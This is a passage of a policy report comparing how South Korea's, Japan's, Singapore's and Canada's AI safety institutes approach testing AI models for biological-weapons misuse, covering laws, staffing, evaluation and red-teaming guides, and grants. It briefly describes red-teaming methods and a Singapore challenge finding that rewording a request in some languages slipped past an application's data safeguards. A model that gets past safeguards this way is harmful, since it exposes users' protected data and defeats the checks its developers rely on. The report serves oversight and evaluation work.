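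### What the AI Basic Act adds

South Korea's AI Basic Act could strengthen the institute's position. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it in December 2024, according to the OECD's online guide to national AI policies. It took effect in January 2026.

Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold the government sets by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The article doesn't mention biological weapons. A developer could reasonably count them among the risks it must assess, but the wording of the Act doesn't require it to run a virology test or give the institute early access to a model.

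Article 12 gives the institute a legal basis and six tasks, which Korea AISI reproduces in its slides. The tasks are to define and analyse risks, study policy, research evaluation methods, work on safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safety measures that Article 32 requires. They cover everything the institute did at Livermore and Pangyo, but they don't give it the power to inspect a model against its developer's wishes. Money Today found no legal channel through which the government could receive models before release, and the ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

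The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These rules cover uses in ten areas, including health care, drinking water, nuclear power and hiring. Lee Jun-ho (2026) explains in the Seoul Shinmun newspaper article *"AI Responsibility" for Harm to Life and Safety* that companies must first decide for themselves whether a service falls into one of these areas. If it does, they must tell users that it relies on AI, manage its risks, protect users and provide human supervision. By September 2026 the ministry had received only a dozen or so requests to confirm a service's status. It was revising its guidelines and planned to publish them by mid-2027.

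These rules probably do little about biological misuse because they depend on where a company uses AI, while the danger from a general chatbot depends on what information it provides and to whom. The rules could count a hospital's diagnostic system as high-impact even if it is useless to an attacker, yet miss a chatbot that can give expert answers about virology because its use falls outside all ten areas.

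CSIS points to another limit: Article 4 excludes AI used for national defence and security. This covers the government's own use of AI in those fields, so it shouldn't prevent the institute from studying how a criminal might misuse a commercial chatbot, but the most sensitive work may happen elsewhere. In March 2025, South Korea set up a separate group on AI and national security, with the National Intelligence Service as the lead coordinator. The CSIS essay recommends giving national security threats to a dedicated institution, on the grounds that the existing institute is concerned mainly with ethics and safety in the private sector. The CBRN workshops took place after the period the essay describes, so that view now seems somewhat dated.

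### Korean tools and American biology

Public evidence indicates that Korea AISI can build testing software, run evaluations and work in Korean without American help, but that knowledge of biological weapons came mainly from the American side. American laboratories led the sessions on chemistry and biology, American organisations supplied the threat analyses, and the State Department supported or convened both meetings.

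"Tutoring" is a fair description of the Livermore workshop, where the Koreans took part in practical exercises and presented little that the institute thought worth reporting. It fits the Pangyo workshop less well. There, five months later, the institute presented several projects of its own, and the Americans may well have learned something from them. American laboratories have less reason to build tests in Korean, and an automated testing platform is useful to anyone who has to examine a new model every few weeks. But even with a better platform, the institute would still need American advice or South Korean specialists from outside its own sections to decide which biological tasks to test.

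Korea AISI may already employ biologists or hold unpublished test results, and the Agency for Defense Development might provide the expertise the institute lacks. However, there is too little public evidence of either to count as demonstrated capacity, and no published biological evaluation by Korea AISI was found.

The director doesn't seem to want all the expertise inside the institute anyway. He told Kim Dong-won that the institute cannot do every kind of safety evaluation, because judging whether an AI system helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different skills from judging whether it encourages addiction in teenagers. He wants specialist companies to do the testing in each field while the institute helps them reach an international standard. This could work well for teenage addiction, but a private company testing for biological weapons risks would need access to dangerous information,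 staff the government trusts with it, and customers willing to pay for tests it might never be able to advertise.

His public examples have also been chemical more often than biological. In a talk on 9 September 2026, he described an American experiment in which AI produced 40,000 toxic substances in six hours, according to *How Many Must Die to Make the News?* (Yeon Ji-an, 2026) in the Financial News. The numbers match a well-known 2022 experiment in which a computer program generated designs for molecules and nobody made them. The story is a legitimate warning about AI in chemistry, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot can guide a beginner through work with a virus.

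South Korea's AI Safety Institute has also cooperated with Britain, but its documented foreign training on biological weapons has come from Americans. In January 2025 its director said he planned to develop international standards with the British. In May 2026 he joined UK AISI at an event in Seoul on the latest International AI Safety Report, where he announced a Korean edition with 26 domestic cases, some of them about misuse. *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), an account by the Korea Development Institute, which co-organised the event, mentions cyberattacks and disruption to jobs but not biological weapons.

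The institute has also asked the government for a shielded testing facility, cut off from outside networks, with computers and evaluation tools that Korean companies could share. The director presented it mainly as a way to stop a testing accident from spreading to other systems. It would also be a safer place to keep sensitive CBRN prompts and models' answers. As of November 2026 the facility was only a request, and the director did not mention a biological programme to go with it.

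## Japan: general evaluation guides for developers

Japan's AI Safety Institute has put most of its public effort into guides that help companies test their own AI systems. Its main evaluation guide has one item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information, and its red-teaming guide doesn't mention biology, so companies that want to test for biological misuse have to find their own biology experts.

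### Twelve ministries and about thirty staff

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. The institute's *About the AI Safety Institute* (2026) lists twelve participating ministries and government offices, including those for health, agriculture, defence, the police and national security. Five research organisations are also affiliated. Four, including the host agency, work mainly on computing, communications or industrial technology. The fifth is RIKEN, a large national research institute that employs many biologists.

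On paper, Japan's AI Safety Institute has links to much of the government's biological expertise. But the five affiliates do not include the Japan Institute for Health Security, which is the national centre for infectious diseases, or any defence research body. No published joint work with either was found.

The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, came from IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo and the insurance group Sompo, where she is still chief data officer. Her staff work in three groups, which handle strategy, evaluation research and safety checks. We found no public evidence that the institute has hired a biologist, though RIKEN lends it some staff and their fields aren't public.

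The institute is small. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office listed it with 31 staff, including people who also work elsewhere, and 380 million yen in supplementary funding for the 2024 fiscal year. It listed UK AISI with more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, and an initial budget of £100 million.

The government has since tried to close some of this gap. The Legal Wire reported that a draft of Japan's first basic plan on AI called for the institute to double its staff immediately. In January 2026 the economy ministry (METI) set out a plan to strengthen the institute. The plan, *Promoting a Fundamental Strengthening of the AI Safety Institute* (2026), blamed weak staffing and funding for the institute's inadequate work on safety and security. No later staff count was found, so it is unclear how far the expansion has got.

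In an urgent proposal of December 2025, the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for the institute to also become a body that AI developers worldwide ask to test frontier models before release. The institute would rely on other organisations at first and build its own technical capacity later. The party took UK AISI as its model, but the specialists it specifically requested were in cybersecurity.

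### Where a biological request fits in the evaluation guide

The institute published its main guide in September 2024 and has revised it twice. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the version of March that year, added advice on systems that handle images. A further revision in July 2026 added AI agents and is listed by the institute only in Japanese. The guide is voluntary and is meant for managers at companies that develop AI systems or provide them to others. It now covers 11 "perspectives", or aspects of a system that they should evaluate:

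- control of toxic output
- prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy protection
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability
- observation and control, which applies only to agents and was new in 2026

The 2025 version mentions CBRN once, under the control of toxic output. Developers should give the system test data involving harmful information, such as information someone could use for cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN purposes. They should then check whether the system leaves this information out of its answer or refuses to reply. The July 2026 version keeps the item in the same place with almost the same wording.

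This item tests a system's safeguards rather than its knowledge. The 2025 guide also supplies no CBRN questions and sets no pass mark. A developer without a biologist could easily write a few crude requests about weapons, see the system refuse them and consider the item complete.

A biological request could also count as high-risk or unintended use. For this category, developers check whether a system produces harmful output when used for a purpose they didn't plan for, and whether it can do so even when used as intended. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot for help with a virus, the request is plainly outside the chatbot's purpose, and the bank can block the whole subject. A drug company's research assistant is much harder to test, because its users have good reasons to ask about viruses and only someone who knows the science can tell which answers would be dangerous if misused.

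The checks for high-risk use are also limited to harm to the end user's life, body, property or rights. In a biological attack, the end user is the attacker and the victims are other people. Elsewhere in the guide, Japan AI Safety Institute recognises that people may deliberately seek harmful information and that others could suffer as a result. But the 2025 version mainly covers direct effects on end users. The 2026 version extends the scope to outside systems, such as networks and databases, and, for agents, to indirect effects where appropriate.

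The 2025 guide's section on data quality also includes a check for whether a system's data contain anything that could be used for cyberattacks or terrorism. That would cover biological terrorism, although the guide doesn't mention it explicitly. Removing dangerous material from training data could be more effective than teaching a model to refuse, but a company that rents a finished model can't do this.

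The additions for agents are more practical. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises developers to check whether an agent can detect and block harmful information in its exchanges with outside systems. It suggests matching the text against a list of words or having another AI agent monitor it. A word list is easy to set up, but in biology it would stop many legitimate researchers and miss any request phrased to avoid the listed terms. The guide gives automated trading, signing contracts for services and publishing material that could sway public opinion as examples of high-risk tasks for agents, but does not include laboratory work.

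### Fifteen steps of red teaming

For deliberate attacks, the Japan AI Safety Institute refers developers to its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025). The guide divides red teaming into three processes with 15 steps. It assumes that companies will recruit "domain experts", meaning people who know the business in which the system operates. For a health-care system, these would be doctors, pharmacists, nurses or specialist lawyers. No version of the guide newer than March 2025 was found.

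That definition works badly for biological misuse, because the danger often has nothing to do with the company's business. A bank would invite bankers to test its chatbot, even if the underlying model could answer advanced questions about virology. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious domain, so nothing in the procedure would lead its developer to consult a biologist.

In the first process, planning, managers decide to form a red team (step 1) and find the money, staff and any outside contractors (step 2). The team studies the system and decides how much inside knowledge its mock attackers should have (step 3), then prepares a place to run the tests (step 4). It also agrees whom to alert if something breaks or an urgent weakness turns up (step 5). A biologist would need to join at step 1, when the company chooses its experts. Step 5 would also need some specialist advice, because a company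 that got a dangerous biological answer out of its system might have to tell the authorities, and the guide doesn't identify which ones.

In the second process, the team plans and carries out its attacks. It starts with risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong and how much damage it would cause (step 6). The guide calls for domain experts at this step, and for biological misuse this is where they matter most, because the scenarios serve as a threat model. The team must consider seven of the guide's perspectives, including toxic output. The institute provides three example tables with a row for each perspective. It fills in only the rows on malicious computer commands, leaked personal information and unfair answers, so companies have to complete the toxic output row themselves.

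The team also ranks scenarios partly by their effect on the business. The guide's examples of damage include lost sales, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. Companies reasonably care about these losses, but they are a poor measure of how much a biological attack matters, since it would mostly hurt people outside the company and might never be traced to its product. The guide also tells companies to consider safety, so a careful team could still rank a biological scenario near the top.

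Next, the team turns its risk scenarios into detailed attack plans (step 7) and carries them out (step 8). It first tries many known ways past safeguards, often with automated tools, then adapts the successful ones and attacks the whole system. Automated tools wrongly flag many attacks as successful, so the institute wants red-teaming experts to check the results by hand. Step 8 also needs a biologist to judge the answers that get through, although the guide doesn't call for a domain expert there.

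The team keeps records throughout (step 9) and restores any defences it switched off (step 10). In the third process it analyses the results (step 11), then writes a report and has the people concerned review it (step 12). The system's managers prepare a final report with help from domain experts (step 13), make improvements (step 14) and later check that the improvements worked (step 15). A biologist would again be useful at step 11, to separate harmless answers from dangerous ones before the managers decide what to fix.

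Reports should include the actual prompts and the system's replies. This is good practice for most weaknesses because engineers need to reproduce the problem, but in biology the report itself could become dangerous. The institute requires strict security for reports, but a company would still need someone qualified to decide what goes into one and who may read it.

An annex, Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), draws on the institute's own trial of the method. The accompanying sample reports describe a chatbot that searches a company's internal business documents. Many Japanese companies use chatbots like this, and the choice of example explains why leaks and malicious commands get so much attention.

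### Tools, datasets and partners

The institute has also released a free evaluation tool and datasets based on the guides, according to its *AISI's Activities in Fiscal Year 2025*. In October 2025 it set up a task force to improve the tool, with members from companies such as NTT and SB Intuitions. A summary of the task force's 2026 report warns against both unsafe AI and AI so restricted that nobody wants to use it. Where the full report introduces the risks, it lists fraud, cyberattacks, discrimination and leaked data, among others, but not biological weapons.

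Japanese developers can also draw test material from AnswerCarefully, a safety dataset from the National Institute of Informatics, one of the AI Safety Institute's five affiliates. It contains Japanese questions that a model should handle with care, along with suitable answers. We could not confirm whether its categories include biological weapons. Even if they do, developers would mainly use the dataset to train models to answer carefully or to test whether they do.

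The institute's published work that comes closest to the life sciences is a separate guide for health-care AI, which one of its working groups wrote for companies with few experts. The guide adapts the general perspectives to medicine's sensitive information and particular risks. The working group is not a substitute for biosecurity staff, because doctors who can judge whether a medical chatbot gives patients safe advice don't necessarily know how someone might misuse a pathogen.

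We found no published biological evaluation by the Japanese institute. Its international testing has not provided one either, because the language test it helped lead for the Network did not cover weapons.

The institute's best-documented American partner is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with which it signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office lists three main areas of cooperation: sharing information and good practice on evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks for models' abilities and risks, and exchanging views on where AI is heading. The list doesn't mention biology or pre-release access. A benchmark developed under the memorandum could cover biology, but there is no public sign of one. The Cabinet Office's account of a threat briefing from Anthropic in November 2025 covers only cyberattacks.

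We also found no published agreement with US CAISI or UK AISI that mentions biology. The public exchanges concern methods and computer security. The red-teaming guide recommends UK AISI's Inspect software, along with tools from Singapore and several American companies, and cites an early American draft on managing misuse risk. In May 2026 Nimura, a researcher at the institute, presented a system for responding to AI incidents, which extends existing cybersecurity practice. NIST posted the slides, *AI-IRS* (2026), on its website.

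### Why Japan writes for companies that use AI

The best argument for Japan's approach is that most Japanese companies use AI models rather than train frontier ones. The institute notes in its red-teaming guide that organisations commonly use models developed by others. In *Expectations for AISI*, a Cabinet Office presentation, Saito Daichi (2026) put private AI investment in 2024 at $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. Only 27% of people in Japan used generative AI that year, compared with 70% of Americans. A government that wants more companies to adopt AI has good reason to start with practical advice on privacy, false information and security, which almost all of them will need.

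Companies that use models built by others can also create new risks. They may retrain a model on specialist material, connect it to private research or give it tools, and any of these changes could make it more capable or weaken its safeguards. The original developer never tested the resulting system, so the institute is right to ask companies to test the whole system rather than rely on the developer's assurances about the model.

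But Japan does train some models of its own. Since February 2024, the government's GENIAC programme has helped Japanese developers pay for the computing power to build foundation models, the general models on which many applications are based. More than 300 people gained development experience in its first round, and a third round began in August 2025, according to AIST (2025). These models may be well behind the American frontier, but their developers still make decisions about training data and safeguards that later users cannot easily reverse, and they would benefit from a ready-made biological test.

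The guides' main weakness on biological misuse is that they leave each company to solve a problem that many companies share. If a hundred Japanese businesses build services on the same American model, the services all inherit that model's knowledge of virology. Hiring a biologist at every company would be wasteful, and most won't do it. One central evaluation of the underlying model would be cheaper and better, and the institute could give companies the results in confidence. Testing by Japanese businesses also wouldn't prevent an attacker from using the original model directly or downloading an open-weight one.

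The Liberal Democratic Party wants the institute to have a pre-release role, which would address part of this problem. The institute would also take over work that the guides now leave to companies, such as finding a biologist, writing the scenarios and judging the answers. It has about 30 staff and its expansion favours cybersecurity, so it would probably have to borrow those skills from RIKEN, the health ministry or a foreign partner.

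## Singapore: language testing and outside biosecurity research

Singapore's AI Safety Institute specialises in how AI systems behave in languages other than English and in whether AI agents leak private data. It does not appear to have published any biological evaluations. Researchers elsewhere at its host university have written about AI and biological weapons, but they study policy rather than test models, and there is no public sign that they have worked with the institute.

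### From digital trust to AI safety

Singapore set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 to lead research on protecting digital information and systems. The government made the centre its AI safety institute in May 2024, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*. The centre does the technical work in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. IMDA also sets policy and deals with foreign governments, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*.

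IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre through a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. The grant also covers research other than AI safety and started more than a year and a half before the centre took on its new role, so it is a poor guide to the institute's own budget. The centre's goal of training 100 researchers in digital trust refers to Singapore's workforce, not its own staff. No published staff figure was found, nor any public evidence that the institute employs a biologist. The 2026 papers listed in the Digital Trust Centre's *Our Publications* include work on authentication and encryption.

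Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the four broad areas of interest the institute started with: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance. Biology could have fitted under several of them. The institute has since narrowed its testing to AI agents and to languages and cultures. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

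### Why languages and data leaks

Singapore was already working on language testing when the institute opened. In May 2024 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that companies can use to check whether an AI application understands local languages and culture. Another government agency contributed a tool for spotting toxic terms in Singlish, the local form of English.

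GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* points out that developers train and test their models mainly in English, which may leave gaps in the safeguards for other languages. American and British testers have less reason than Singapore to look for those gaps in Malay. By specialising in them, Singapore could become a co-leader of the Network's testing work within months of opening its institute, whereas it would have started well behind Britain in biology.

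The interest in data leaks and fraud fits IMDA's job of promoting the digital economy. Companies want agents for office work and customer service but will hesitate to use ones that leak customers' details. Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic tasks of this kind. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled data along the way, which a check of only the final result would have missed. Such a check would also miss intermediate mistakes by an agent that assists with laboratory work.

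Most of the institute's other publications since 2025 also concern languages or agents. Besides taking part in the Network's joint tests, it translated local safety benchmarks with Japan and studied with Canada whether AI graders judge consistently in different languages. The institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. The institute summarises the results as inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages.

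IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that, in some languages, an application did not recognise that "special words", "secret phrase" and "protected information" meant the same thing. An attacker could therefore get past a safeguard by rewording a simple question. IMDA suggests that the models were trained on too little text in those languages. Safeguards against biological requests could fail in the same way, and the institute has the language skills to test whether they do.

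### The Singapore Consensus

Biology gets much more attention in the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from two expert conferences in Singapore. The first edition, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), followed an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It has a section on assessing dangerous capabilities, and its introduction uses the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons to show that the same safeguard can count either as part of an AI system or as an outside control on it.

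The second edition is more specific. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that AI models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some biochemical benchmarks, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Under the heading "Biological and chemical security", they call for:

- uplift studies, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
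- shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data
- methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in
- screening further up the supply chain, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA

The call for thresholds concerns work that ministers promised in Seoul in 2024 but did not complete. Singapore's computer scientists could contribute most to filtering training data and removing knowledge from models, which are mostly machine learning problems. DNA screening is more a job for biotechnology companies and their regulators than for an AI institute.

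Singapore deserves credit for bringing the experts together, but the Consensus is weak evidence of biological expertise in its own institute. IMDA officials helped steer and coordinate the 2026 edition, while its three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and the research organisation Concordia AI. The list of contributors shows no affiliations with health-security centres. Bengio and colleagues also stress that the document is a scientific consensus and not a policy, so it doesn't commit the institute to anything. A search found no published work by the institute on any of the four biological priorities, but the second edition came out only in July 2026, so new projects may not have had time to appear.

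### Guidance for companies

Singapore's main guidance on chatbots and similar systems is its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. The Straits Times article *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* describes such frameworks as reference guides that help businesses use AI safely. It is unconfirmed whether this one deals specifically with biological weapons. Even if it does, it is guidance for businesses, so each company would still have to find its own biologist, as with the Japanese guides.

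A newer framework for AI agents recommends limiting what an agent can access, requiring human approval for riskier actions, testing agents before use and monitoring them afterwards. In October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents, and it consulted the institute and more than 20 companies on the kit. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, the kit checks which tools and information an agent used, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. These checks mainly help a company control its own agent and offer much less protection against a person who deliberately uses a model to cause harm.

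Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital development, did discuss deliberate misuse that month. She warned that malicious users can turn to open models, where they can bypass safeguards and hide their activity. Her examples in CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* were cyberattacks and scams. The warning applies at least as strongly to biology, especially as Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

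### Partners and access to models

The institute sought American and British partners early. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes discussions with both countries' institutes about joint research, shared methods and training for experts, but does not mention biology. The best-documented result is a 2024 pilot test that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, partly to see how testing tools could work together. Compatible tools would make it easier for Singapore to run a British biological test, if Britain were willing to share one.

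Singapore has also approached AI companies directly. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to look for ways to give Singapore access to frontier models for safety and security testing, including tests in different languages. Microsoft has similar agreements with UK AISI and US CAISI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. In October 2026 the digital ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic covering model evaluation and incident response. Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann said that working with institutes such as Singapore's helps reveal the risks of new models "as they're being developed", according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. The published accounts don't mention biological testing or include a commitment to pre-release access, although Mann's remark seems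 to suggest such access.

In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined 21 other leaders in calling for mandatory testing of models before deployment, with enough access for qualified independent evaluators, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. If companies agreed, Singapore would still have to find evaluators qualified in biology or accept another country's results.

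FAR.AI, an American non-profit that recently opened an office in Singapore, is one possible source of help. It leads research on CBRN risk modelling for the European Commission's AI Office. Its project with IMDA studies how persuasive chatbots are and how they might affect vulnerable users, not CBRN risk, according to the press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026).

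### Biosecurity research at the same university

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank, is also part of Nanyang Technological University. Its researchers published three pieces on AI and biology in 2025. The first, a May commentary titled *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, dealt mainly with biological design tools, which are AI systems that help scientists engineer proteins and other biological material. The AI Safety Institute's published tests cover general chatbots and agents, not these specialised tools.

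In August RSIS turned to chatbots in *Strengthening Transparency at the AI-Biotech Nexus*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned that its future models would probably reach a "High" level of capability in biology, at which they might help people with only basic training create biological threats. The commentary also raised the problem of cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for remote customers.

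In the policy report that followed in December, *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025) argue that the rules for AI and those for the life sciences have developed separately, leaving gaps where the two fields meet. Companies and universities can do powerful research with little government oversight. It is also unclear how responsibility is divided between the developer of a model and the scientist who uses it.

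The paper gives a sensible account of the regulatory problem but contains no new evidence about what AI models can do. It relies on warnings from OpenAI and on other people's evaluations, and its examples of language models are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were much less capable than the best models by December 2025. It describes how someone might misuse several kinds of tool but does not rank the dangers or estimate how likely each one is. A tester would need that ranking to decide what to examine first. The paper was also written before Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial, so it could not take into account the trial's less alarming results.

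Their proposals are for ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying that countries obey it, they want the region to concentrate on openness. The December report recommends that ASEAN:

- use its existing and planned health and biosecurity networks to discuss AI risks
- encourage scientists and companies to regulate themselves
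- agree on common principles, such as accountability and traceability
- help members with less technical capacity to build safeguards
- involve scientists, ethicists, businesses and civil society

As a more concrete alternative to self-regulation, the August commentary proposed that member states voluntarily report to one another their policies, oversight arrangements and ethical guidelines on AI and biosecurity. This would at least show which governments had no policy. Self-regulation is a weaker answer to the commentary's main concern, misuse by novices, because a professional code of conduct, such as the one from the Biorisk Association of Singapore, has little influence on people who have never belonged to the profession.

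None of the proposals involves testing AI models, and none of the three publications mentions Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The Asia Centre for Health Security (ACHS) is another potential partner. Its four focus areas are biorisk management; biosecurity and international security; law and governance; and outbreak preparedness. Mely Caballero-Anthony, who co-wrote the August and December publications, leads its work on biosecurity and international security, which closely connects the centre to the research at RSIS. No joint work between the institute and either organisation was found.

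### What the division of labour leaves out

Singapore's choice to specialise is easy to defend. It would be wasteful for every country to build its own team of virologists, and the larger institutes could easily neglect the danger of safeguards that work only in English. The institute gained a leading role in the Network through its language work, and it probably could not have done so by repeating British biological tests on a smaller scale.

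Singapore's biosecurity researchers cannot fill the gap the institute leaves. They can advise ASEAN governments to demand safeguards, but they can't tell them whether a particular model's safeguards work in Malay. A British test in English wouldn't show this either. The institute could find out by translating an existing list of requests that models should refuse, such as SecureBio's, if the owners agreed to share it, and testing models with it. It could begin with only open-weight models.

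Such a test would also be useful to Britain and the United States, which have the biologists but fewer speakers of the region's languages. The institute would need biologists who can read those languages to judge the models' answers. It is more likely to find them in Singapore's hospitals and life-science departments than at RSIS or in a centre for digital trust.

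## Canada: research grants and government projects

Canada's AI safety institute works through grants for university researchers and projects chosen by the government. By the end of March 2026 the grant programme had announced 24 projects, none of them about biology. The government has published only a few examples of its own projects, and those aren't about biology either. The institute has given advice on handling dangerous test data, including data about biological weapons, but we found no published biological evaluation.

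### Two channels

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is part of the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). It started with C$50 million over five years, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI. More than half of that money goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity in Toronto, under an agreement that ISED's *Grants and Contributions* lists at C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029. CIFAR spends the money on research that scientists propose themselves.

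The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs the second channel. Its task is to work on government priorities "like cybersecurity and national security", as Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. Sensitive work on biological weapons would fit better here than in a university grant. The minister's briefing gives a total of 13 projects and mentions deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. It doesn't list all 13 or explain what the benchmarks measure, so some of this work could involve biology.

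*Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports, citing a senior official, that when the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened, the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release. By July 2026, the institute's public page named two groups of risks: synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". A chatbot that helped someone grow a virus would fit the second group, but the page doesn't mention biology, and no later version that does was found.

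The minister's briefing mentions biological weapons once, in a reference to the declaration governments adopted at Britain's 2023 AI summit. Officials therefore knew about the risk but did not include it in the institute's research priorities for 2025–26, which were general: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and making them safer.

### Twenty-four grants

CIFAR has announced four rounds of projects. Brooks (2025) describes the first in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, and Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* covers the second. Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, and Davidson (2026), *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, cover the other two.

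| Announced | Projects | Funding | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 each | Misinformation, trustworthy language models, safety in practical use |
| November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 each | AI-generated evidence in court, bias against dialects |
| February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 each for the first year | Alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people intend |
| March 2026 | 8 | Just over C$1 million in total | Political persuasion, Indigenous governance, certification, artificial empathy and other social questions |

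In the project closest to biology, Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto is designing a safety system for self-driving chemistry laboratories, which run experiments with little human involvement. The system combines a recorder like an aircraft's black box, several AI agents that supervise the work, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions. Brooks describes the project as laboratory safety work and doesn't mention deliberate misuse. A tamper-proof record could still help investigators trace a dangerous order, and biological laboratories run by robots might need something similar.

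Other projects could help address dangerous capabilities in general. Gauthier Gidel, at the Montreal AI institute Mila, is building a tool that automatically finds weaknesses in language models, using methods from attacks on image systems. A red team could use it to look for prompts that get past biological safeguards.

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on the statistics of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, such as unusual jailbreaks. Such failures are a serious problem in biology, where a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Even if a model refused all 398 harmful requests on SecureBio's list, a tester couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it would answer about one in 130 similar requests. Better statistics would give a more accurate estimate of the remaining risk.

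The 24 grants add up to a little over C$4 million, or about 15% of CIFAR's budget for the programme. Hemmadi reported that the programme would also help Canada's three national AI institutes hire safety scientists, and CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) highlights two programme projects outside the 24 grants, Mila's work on companion chatbots and the Vector Institute's study of the reliability of 11 leading models. Even with this other spending, the programme doesn't seem to have left out biology for lack of money.

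### A roadmap without a route

The first priorities of CIFAR's programme came from what is now called the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded Mila, chairs the report and also received one of the programme's first ten grants. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*, the full edition included a warning that models with better reasoning might help malicious users develop diseases.

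The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is more worrying. It describes AI systems that can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The report does not establish how much practical obstacles still hinder attackers, which is also the main uncertainty after Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

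None of this led to a visible biological programme, partly because the report surveys risks without making specific recommendations. It also covers cyberattacks, discrimination, privacy, copyright and unemployment, so CIFAR could follow it closely without funding any biological research.

The programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, told a webinar in early 2025 that they would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a superhuman AI might threaten humanity, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The article listed deepfakes, misinformation, threats to privacy, and bias as near-term risks. Biological misuse doesn't require superhuman AI, so it could reasonably have been included, but the evidence was more mixed then. A literature review from Cohere for AI, the research arm of the Canadian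 company Cohere, had just concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk. That conclusion is harder to defend now that models outscore virologists on written tests.

The grants also suited computer scientists better than biosecurity researchers. A Catalyst Grant in the first round lasted one year and supported up to two postdoctoral researchers. That is enough to develop a new way of attacking a model, but far too little for a laboratory trial. The directors wanted results to be public and generally open source, but a good test of weapons knowledge has to stay partly secret. Researchers proposed the projects, so CIFAR could fund a biological one only if someone applied, and its announcements don't show whether anyone did.

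The 2026 edition came too late to influence the first 12 projects. The next two rounds focused on alignment and the social sciences, so a later round would be a fairer test of whether CIFAR has taken up the new warnings.

### What evaluators should publish and withhold

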